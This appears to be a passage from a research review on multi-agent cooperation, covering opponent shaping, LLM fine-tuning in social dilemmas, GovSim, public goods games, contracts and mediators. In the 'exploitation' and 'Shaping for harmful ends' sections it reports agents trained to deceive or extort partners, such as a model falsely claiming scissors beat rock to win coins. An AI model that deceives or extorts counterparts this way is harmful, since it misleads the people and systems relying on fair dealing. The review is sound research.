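A*(t) = A₁(t) + β · γ · S(t) · A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t

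Here A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, and S(t) measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting more. The discount is γ, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The added term makes actions that help the partner more likely if things have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the partner more likely if they have gone badly.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the only previous round had an advantage of +1 for the agent, S is 0.9 and the new advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.43, so the agent learns to cooperate more. If the previous round had an advantage of −1, the new advantage is −3.43, and the agent learns to cooperate much less. An ordinary learner would use −1 in both cases.

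Advantage Alignment takes less computation than LOLA because it needs only quantities that ordinary training already produces for each agent. The learner does not simulate its partner's next update or calculate second derivatives. LOLA's correction contains a second derivative for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Calculated in full, that is a million numbers for two networks of a thousand parameters each, and 49 billion billion for two models of 7 billion. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's correction has a similar form to Advantage Alignment's, so their method keeps LOLA's central idea while avoiding most of the computation. However, the learner must know its partner's rewards during training.

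They tested the method in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game, a bargaining game and the seven-player Melting Pot game Commons Harvest. For Commons Harvest they used Melting Pot's own test with unfamiliar bots. Their best agent out of ten training runs scored 1.63 on average, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. This is good evidence that the method can handle images and more than two players, although Melting Pot's score doesn't measure how well the bots do.

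### Fine-tuning language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), several of whom developed Advantage Alignment, started with an ordinary training method called GRPO. It estimates how good an attempt was by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. They used it to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters to maximise their own rewards in three games of ten rounds.

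- In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt called the two actions A and B and did not name the game, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read. The payoffs were 3, 0, 5 and 1.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. If they claim more than there is, they share it in proportion to their claims.
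- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message before they make their claims.

In Trust-and-Split, the players' combined score is highest if they tell the truth and let the winner take all ten coins. The winner then gets 100 points and the loser none, and since each player holds the winning hand half the time, both average 50. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5.

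Every model trained with GRPO ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started out earning more than greedy play would bring, then gradually fell to that level. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The derivation at the start of this section therefore also applies to language models, at least small ones that train against themselves, even though they start with cooperative habits from earlier training.

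Piche and colleagues then applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B with three practical changes. They trained only a small set of added parameters, estimated advantages from groups of complete games that shared the same random events, and had the model play half its games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average points per round over eight training runs. Where two figures appear, the first is for the agent named first.

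| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Always cooperative with greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with always cooperative | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

The greedy and cooperative agents in Split No-Comm followed fixed rules. Those in Trust-and-Split were language models trained with GRPO, either on their own rewards or on the sum of both players' rewards.

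The Advantage Alignment agents lost very little against greedy partners, while agents that always cooperated lost a lot. When paired with each other, the Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86 per cent of the best possible result in Split No-Comm. They also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, so they are cooperative only with partners that would retaliate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3 with each other in three runs. Without the shaping term, and with everything else unchanged, they averaged 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. The researchers also instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

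Another experiment shows why resistance to exploitation matters. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to earn as much as it could from a fixed partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both 2025 models ran with low reasoning effort, so stronger models may not be fooled so easily. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

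The method was not reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the average of 41.6 mixes near-success with complete failure. Three runs used Olmo3 7B, a model from a different family, with the same settings. All three broke down after about 400 steps, and the model began producing malformed text. This may only mean that each model needs its own settings, but so far the positive results come from a single model family.

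One run of the experiments took about 6 hours on a single high-end graphics chip in the prisoner's dilemma and about 48 hours in Trust-and-Split. Both are less time than a billion training steps took in the older Melting Pot software. By 2025, limited computing power was no longer a good reason to study this question in a grid world first.

### Can varied partners do the same job?

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents may not need a special shaping rule. They train agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, one for the first move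 and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

Agents from this mixed training learned to cooperate with each other under two quite different learning algorithms. In tests that removed parts of the design, agents ended up defecting if they either trained only against another learner or received a description of their partner at the start of each game.

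Their explanation has three steps, and they tested each one separately.

1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out how its partner plays and adapt during the game. It does this by in-context learning, which means that it responds to the history of the game without any change to its network's weights.
2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. The researchers froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to push it into unfair cooperation. The extortioner earned about 0.9 a round with one algorithm and 1.25 with the other.
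3. When two extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating. The changes within each game then carry over into the weights, and both become more cooperative.

This account explains why telling agents about their partners prevents cooperation. An agent that already knows its partner's type does not need to adapt during the game, so other agents cannot shape it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* had proposed the same sequence for populations that mix ordinary learners with slower-learning agents, which train on stretches of play that span many of their partners' updates. Weis and colleagues add that ordinary training can produce this sequence if the partners vary enough.

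The third step was less stable with one of the two algorithms. Pairs of extortioners trained with that algorithm began to cooperate, but in some training runs they later went back to defecting.

Each agent is a small recurrent network, not a language model. It reads a sequence one item at a time, has 128 hidden units, and is trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. One of the algorithms first trains the network to predict 200,000 games between random strategies and then adds 20,000 new games in each of 30 phases. This resembles how language models learn to predict text before further training, and language models are also good at in-context learning. Weis and colleagues therefore expect the result to carry over to language models, but they have not tested this.

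The language-model experiments give only a hint about whether it will. When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term, all of their agents became greedy, even though they still played half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Earlier versions of one model are probably much more alike than random strategies, so this result does not refute the theory. A direct test would fine-tune a language model with ordinary rewards against a wide range of partners, including some that retaliate.

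### How far this is from use

Both tests of transfer used only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to any number of agents by adding one shaping term for each co-player, but whether the method works for ten language models in a long negotiation is unknown. Richer games are difficult even for small networks. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tests a method that tries to influence what other agents believe. It reports better behaviour in controlled games, but its results in games with hidden roles depended heavily on the quality of the agents' value estimates.

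None of these papers reports that a leading AI company has used opponent shaping to train a model it sells. That is weak evidence that none has, since companies publish little about how they train their models. But there is also a practical obstacle, because Advantage Alignment needs both players' rewards during training. A company can supply these if it trains a model against copies of itself, but not if the partner belongs to a competitor.

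Other researchers have used multi-agent reinforcement learning on language models for simpler purposes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models to write Python programs together, with one writing helper functions for the other. Both received the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. This is useful for teams of agents with a single owner, but it avoids the conflict of interest found in social dilemmas.

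The larger testbeds contributed little to opponent shaping. LOLA appeared three years before the 2020 agenda, and most of the evidence for it and its successors comes from payoff tables and the Coin Game's nine-square grid. Melting Pot provided one test of whether Advantage Alignment could handle more complex games. The foundation's grants supported the Oxford group, whose model-free approach Marta Emili Garcia Segura and colleagues extended to language models in 2025 with ShapeLLM. The Montreal group credits Canadian research programmes for its funding. Advantage Alignment therefore shows that cooperative AI researchers were asking a worthwhile question, but it only weakly supports building elaborate grid worlds to answer it.

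### Shaping for harmful ends

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the Oxford method did this to an ordinary learner. The shaper first used tit-for-tat to get the learner to cooperate consistently, then switched between extortion and outright defection.

In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it would like to fund work on scaling opponent shaping up to language-model agents. It also warns that such research is potentially dual-use, meaning that progress could do more harm than good, and says it will not fund projects whose risks seem to outweigh their benefits. It is especially interested in methods that lead to good results for everyone if all agents adopt them, that leave no agent with a reason to switch to another method, and that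 still work if some agents do not adopt them. Some evidence suggests that Advantage Alignment does well on the first and third criteria. Its behaviour towards unconditional cooperators is a reason for caution, because many of today's assistants may be closer to that type than to tit-for-tat.

Deployed language models may be open to shaping even though their weights do not change during a conversation. In the second step of the explanation by Weis and colleagues, a new agent learned to extort a frozen agent that adapted only within a game. If language models respond to a partner's behaviour in a similar way, a company could train a negotiating agent to exploit a competitor's model without affecting that model's training.

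Piche and colleagues acknowledge that showing how to out-negotiate larger models may cause harm in the short term, but they believe that exposing the weakness will be better in the long run. They have published all their code.

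## Free-riding and contracts: earlier findings checked on language models

Besides training methods, the grid-world research produced findings about how groups of self-interested agents behave. Two of them can be compared with later experiments on language models. The first is that agents pursuing their own rewards tend to exhaust a shared resource or leave others to provide something everyone uses. The second is that binding agreements can prevent this.

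### Twelve learners in an orchard

A few months after the Gathering experiments, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve independent learners into a larger orchard. An apple can grow back only if other apples remain within two squares of its spot, and the chance at each step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. A patch that the agents pick bare therefore stays bare until the next episode. Each agent does best by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone leaves some apples. Economists call this a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is gone for the others.

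As in Gathering, the agents could also fire a beam, which here put another player out of the game for 25 steps.

For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful and the group's total harvest was close to its eventual peak. The agents then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500, because the agents had learned to keep rivals away from scarce apples by shooting them out of the game. With fewer players picking, the orchard was under less pressure, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its early level. When the researchers disabled shooting, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

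In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could shoot. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. When every agent could shoot and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, harvests became much more unequal.

Economists would have expected most of this. Theory already predicted overuse, and Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom had reported in 2008 that people playing a similar real-time game often divided the resource into territories. Perolat and colleagues describe their results as broadly compatible with earlier theory. They added a model of how a group moves from plenty to collapse and back when nobody negotiates, and showed that all the agents can become more skilled while the group earns less. They could not tell why from individual rewards, so they measured the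 group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, which is how much of the time players were still in the game.

### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, the first well-known counterpart for language models. In one of its three settings, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months. The other settings, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

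When the lake is full, each of the five agents can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over a year. But if one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and all five take 10 from then on, the lake starts months two to seven with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the agents empty it in month seven.

Each model played 15 runs, five in each setting.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
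|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Most of the eight models at the bottom used up the resource in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 units. Greed alone doesn't explain this well. If the other four fishers take 10 tons each, an agent that takes the remaining 60 gets half of what it could have caught over a year with everyone holding back. An agent that cares only about its own total should therefore hold back, as long as it expects the others to.

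Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions. They tested this by adding a warning to the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the warning said the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and gave the amount. Agents that received it preserved the resource significantly better. This suggests that the models had failed to calculate the sustainable amount rather than been unwilling to cooperate, although the warning may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted.

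Conversation helped too, reducing overuse by 21 per cent. The researchers also added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, which the agents in the orchard could not have done because they could only shoot.

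Piatti and colleagues write that they followed Perolat and colleagues in measuring the group's outcome in several ways, and they use the same formula for equality.

### Reasoning models that give less

Fishing too much and contributing too little are closely related problems. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies contributions in groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. If all seven agents share one pool, a token creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.23 to the giver, so an agent that wants as many tokens as possible in that round gives nothing.

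Each agent chooses one of two groups before contributing. In one group, members can spend a token to give another member one token or take three away, while in the other nobody can reward or punish. The design comes from an experiment with people that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006. Their participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions and contributed nearly everything.

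| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
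| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the ordinary models, and o1-mini's explanation was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation.

The paper's title overstates what these figures show. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so they may share features other than reasoning that make them contribute less. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with the amount of reasoning, though its high-effort result and that of o1-preview each come from a single run. The prompt also began by naming the public goods game, so a model trained on economics textbooks could recognise it. The main patterns did hold when the researchers varied the payoffs and presented the game as a story, but they ran these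 checks on only two models.

Even when the models contributed as much as people, they used sanctions differently. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

### Remembering too much

Cooperation between selfish players in a repeated game depends on memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds language-model agents could see, from none to 80. Seven open-weight models played four repeated games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise their long-term reward and said that another round would almost certainly follow.

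The table shows how often the agents cooperated in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
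| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some memory helped the models cooperate, as theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time when they could see just one past round. A longer memory often reduced cooperation. In theory this need not happen, because two players who can cooperate by remembering two rounds can do the same when they remember eighty, by ignoring the rest.

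Liu and colleagues suggest that the models keep reacting to old defections. If an agent defects once by accident, a partner that sees only the last two rounds no longer sees the defection three rounds later, while a partner that sees eighty rounds keeps reading about it and every retaliation that followed. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, all five models they tested cooperated much more. This shows that the content of the history mattered, not just its length. But a sensible player that reciprocates cooperation would also cooperate more after reading a cooperative history, so the test does not show that the models were judging badly.

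They report that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. The 18 are all those where cooperation did not stay at 95 per cent or more, so they include Mistral in the trust game, where it fell only from 38 to 35 per cent.

The researchers also found that cooperation usually declined less when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. They then trained Mistral on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It played against copies of itself, so the experiment could not show whether it would let a selfish partner exploit it, as the unconditional cooperators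 did in the opponent-shaping experiments.

### The same result for different reasons

These experiments partly agree with the grid-world results. Groups of language models often use up a common resource, and some models leave others to contribute to a public good. Results from newer models match the grid-world results more closely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in one-round games, with instructions to maximise their own points. Five defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

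But similar outcomes can have different causes. A reward-trained agent defects because defecting earned it more during training. A language model may never have received a reward in the game it is playing. Its behavior depends on the human writing it was trained on, its fine-tuning and the instructions in its prompt. This explains why Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens and o1-mini gave 5.4 in a game with the same payoffs.

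Skill also had opposite effects in the two settings. The learners in the orchard caused a collapse by getting better at picking apples, while in GovSim the weakest models exhausted the shared resource first and the strongest lasted longest.

The remedies also differ. To make a reward-trained agent cooperate, researchers usually have to change its rewards, its partners or the way it learns. Language models, by contrast, behaved differently when given a sentence about next month's fish or a false record of past kindness, even though no payoff changed. A researcher who knew only the grid-world results would probably have tried to solve the problem by changing the payoffs.

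The causes become more alike once rewards shape the models. Piche and colleagues found that small language models became greedy when trained on their own scores. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a milder pressure, in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. The average score in one-round games fell from an already low 0.072 to 0.021, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The grid-world finding is therefore a better guide to what happens when people select or train models for their own gain than to how a given model will behave when it first faces a dilemma.

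### Paying each other to cooperate

When agents gain by defecting, one solution is to change the rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learners agree on contracts that transfer reward between agents depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. Every agent can still take any action afterwards, but the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

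One example uses the prisoner's dilemma, with each year in prison counting as −1. Under the contract, a suspect who testifies transfers 1.5 to the other.

| What they do | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first testifies | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only the second testifies | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both testify | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

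With the contract, each suspect does better by staying silent, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other stays silent and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other does not. Any payment above 1 has this effect. Both suspects have a reason to sign, since each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any game where the players can see the full situation and each other's actions, if one player can propose any contract up to a certain size, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

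The proof depends on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one. The proposer keeps everything above that, so it does best by making the total payoff as large as possible. In the example, the suspects would get −2 each without a contract, and the best possible total is also −2. The proposer can reach that total and take the entire gain by adding a signing fee of 1 to the contract above. It then gets 0, and the other suspect gets −2, the same as without a contract.

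Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness. Limiting payments would reduce it but might also lower the total reward. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can propose contracts, because an agent may choose a contract to improve its bargaining position against the next proposer. The theorem also assumes that agents can transfer reward and that something enforces the payments. It doesn't strictly apply to most of the grid worlds, because players there see only part of the map.

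The researchers ran experiments with two, four and eight agents, and had to decide in advance what a contract could cover. In Clean Up, agents could negotiate only how many points an agent would get for removing a piece of waste, from 0 to 0.2. In Harvest, which poses the same dilemma as the orchard above, they could set a penalty of up to 10 points for eating an apple where few other apples were left. This helped the agents a good deal, much as the hand-designed rewards did in the Melting Pot contest.

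Ordinary training on games with contracts worked well in simple cases but poorly in Clean Up with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge a contract's worth before they had learned how to behave under it. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then taught them which ones to propose and accept. In the larger games, this almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to choose every agent's actions for the common good. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much space that there was hardly a dilemma.

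### Letting a mediator play

Another solution is a mediator that plays on behalf of any agent that agrees, while the others play for themselves. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 0, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator loses 5. The mediator cooperates if both players hand over their decision, and defects if only one does. A player who uses the mediator gets 2 if the other does too, and otherwise gets what it would have got by defecting, so it never does worse than by defecting and sometimes does better.

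Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had proved that a mediator of this kind can achieve the highest total payoff in any game where the players have identical positions. Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator together with the agents, for cases where nobody knows the best strategy in advance. Agents sometimes declined to use a mediator trained only to raise the group's total payoff, because they did better on their own or could exploit those who had signed up. The researchers solved this by also requiring the mediator to make participation worthwhile. They tested the method in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, not in large grid worlds.

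### Four mechanisms for language models

Tewolde and colleagues then compared contracts and mediators with two older ways of supporting cooperation, using language models in place of trained agents. They used four dilemmas:

- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1.
- A traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the cheaper seller also takes $2 from the other, so each gains by undercutting until both reach $2.
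- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds.
- A public goods game with three players.

Each game came with one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same agents kept playing each other, with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Under reputation, agents changed partners each round and could see their partner's record. Under mediation and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

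In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. With repetition, for example, the threat of lasting retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is above 50 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this, but full defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Christoffersen and colleagues needed a single proposer to rule it out, and Tewolde and colleagues dropped that feature.

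The scores are averages over the four games and six models, from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. The last column shows the score after the simulated users switched to the models that earned most.

| Mechanism | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
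| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts worked best, though their margin of error slightly overlaps with mediation's. Much of the gap between the two comes from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to use a good mediator. Once users had moved away from such models, repetition, mediation and contracts all led to nearly full cooperation. Selection for individual gain made outcomes worse without a mechanism but better with these three.

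Contracts also had the weakness that the theory predicted. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 1.138, more than it could earn if everyone cooperated and nobody paid anyone else, so the extra must have come from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

The models handled reputation badly, and not as theory or human behaviour would suggest. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving them more information about other players reduced cooperation further. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that more history can do harm, though here the partners kept changing.

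The models' written reasons mostly cited their own payoffs and what the other players would probably do, so the causes here look closer to those in game theory. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and GPT-5.2, which classified the reasons, was also one of the models tested.

### What the reinforcement-learning stage added

Most of the ideas about free-riding came from economics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment with people, and GovSim's fishing rules come from economic studies of shared resources. The measures of group outcomes came from the orchard, and they are useful but would have been easy to invent without it. The orchard's most original lesson, that growing skill can make a group poorer, has not carried over to language models in any simple way.

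Phillip Christoffersen and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had developed the contract method for reinforcement learners, helped write a 2023 workshop paper that tried it on language-model agents. Tewolde and colleagues cite that paper, but trace contracts to the economist Ronald Coase's work of 1960 and mediators to Monderer and Tennenholtz. They write that the ideas behind their proofs were already known. They could probably have designed the same benchmark without the reinforcement-learning papers, although they had learned from those papers that a contract might be efficient but unfair.

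Language models also make it easier to test the same agent under different mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under another. A language model can read the rules of all four mechanisms. It can also write a contract about anything it can describe, so researchers don't have to design the terms by hand, which Christoffersen and colleagues had named as a main obstacle to using contracts in realistic settings.

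The funding behind *CoopEval* supports the same conclusion. One of its senior authors is Vincent Conitzer, whose lab at Carnegie Mellon received the Cooperative AI Foundation's largest early grant, for theory. Another author, Emanuel Tewolde, holds one of the foundation's doctoral fellowships. The foundation can therefore reasonably claim some credit for the paper, but more for its spending on game theory than on testbeds.

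The two lines of work have also begun to share authors. Joel Leibo, who worked on the orchard, and Zhijing Jin, who worked on GovSim, co-wrote a 2026 paper with Guzman Piedrahita on whether elected leaders help groups of language models cooperate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) cites that paper and builds on GovSim.

The reinforcement-learning work on contracts may matter more when the games get longer. Each dilemma in *CoopEval* involves a single decision, unless the game is repeated, and Tewolde and colleagues leave multi-step games for future research. In Clean Up, Christoffersen and colleagues found that agents could fail even when offered a good contract, because they had not learned how to act under it. Game theory does not predict this failure, because it assumes that players already know how to carry out their plans.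 A language-model agent that signs a sensible contract for a long project may have the same problem.

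## Whether a better choice was available at the time

Game theory and experiments with people supplied many of the ideas that researchers later tested on language models. In 2020, anyone who wanted to study cooperation between AI systems could have worked on those directly instead of using grid worlds. They could also have studied negotiation in ordinary language, experimented with the first large language models, or waited.

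| Option in 2020–22 | What it needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | A few theorists and almost no computing | Real AI systems might not behave like the agents in the theory |
| Experiments with people | Participants, payments and a program for them to play against | People may treat machines differently once they are used to them |
| Negotiation in ordinary language | Records of human negotiations, and a system that could both talk and plan | Poor language skills can look like unwillingness to cooperate |
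| Early language models | Access to GPT-3 and a set of test scenarios | The first models did not reliably follow instructions |
| Waiting | Nothing at first | Less time later, and fewer trained researchers |

### Theory and experiments with people

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group in London that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, especially through conflict between AI systems. Clifton (2020) set out the center's research programme in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, eleven months before Dafoe and colleagues published theirs. Only one of the programme's six research areas is about current machine learning.

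One theoretical idea in the programme is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts without really valuing it, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. For example, an agent could pretend to care that nobody presses a harmless button, and make this slightly easier to threaten than its real interests. The payoffs in Clifton's example are as follows, with the target's real payoff first and the threatener's second.

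| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

If the target refuses, threatening the button leaves the threatener 0.1 better off, and the target loses nothing when the threatener presses it. If the target gives in, threatening the button changes nothing for either side.

Clifton lists several difficulties. The threatener has to believe that the target will act as if the button mattered, and the target has to be as ready to give in as before. These difficulties would arise for almost any kind of agent, so a theorist could work on them in 2020 without guessing which kind would matter later. But Clifton acknowledges that the formal tools might be of limited use for understanding the systems people build, particularly machine-learning systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

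This alternative still received substantial funding despite the choice of grid worlds. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the funder that committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation also gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon for Vincent Conitzer's lab. The $3 million is nearly twice the total of the foundation's seven early grants.

Experiments with people were also cheap. Clifton wanted to know when people believe a machine's promises and threats, and pointed out that people often don't behave as game theory predicts. For example, they turn down unfair shares of a sum of money even when refusing leaves them with nothing. Results like these are still useful, since researchers now use them as a baseline for language models, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did with an experiment from 2006. However, they describe people, and nobody in 2020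 could be sure that AI agents would learn human habits from human writing.

Negotiation in ordinary language was a realistic option for a large company. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained neural networks to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. In November 2022 its parent company, Meta, announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, with people online. DeepMind could have attempted something similar, but a university group with one grant probably could not.

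### What early language models could have shown

The language-model option is easier to judge because Chan, Riché and Clifton tried it on the GPT-3 family in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023). They turned simple games into short stories and asked the models what one of the characters should do. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, one in which a party decides how to share something, and one in which the injured party chooses a punishment for someone who broke an agreement.

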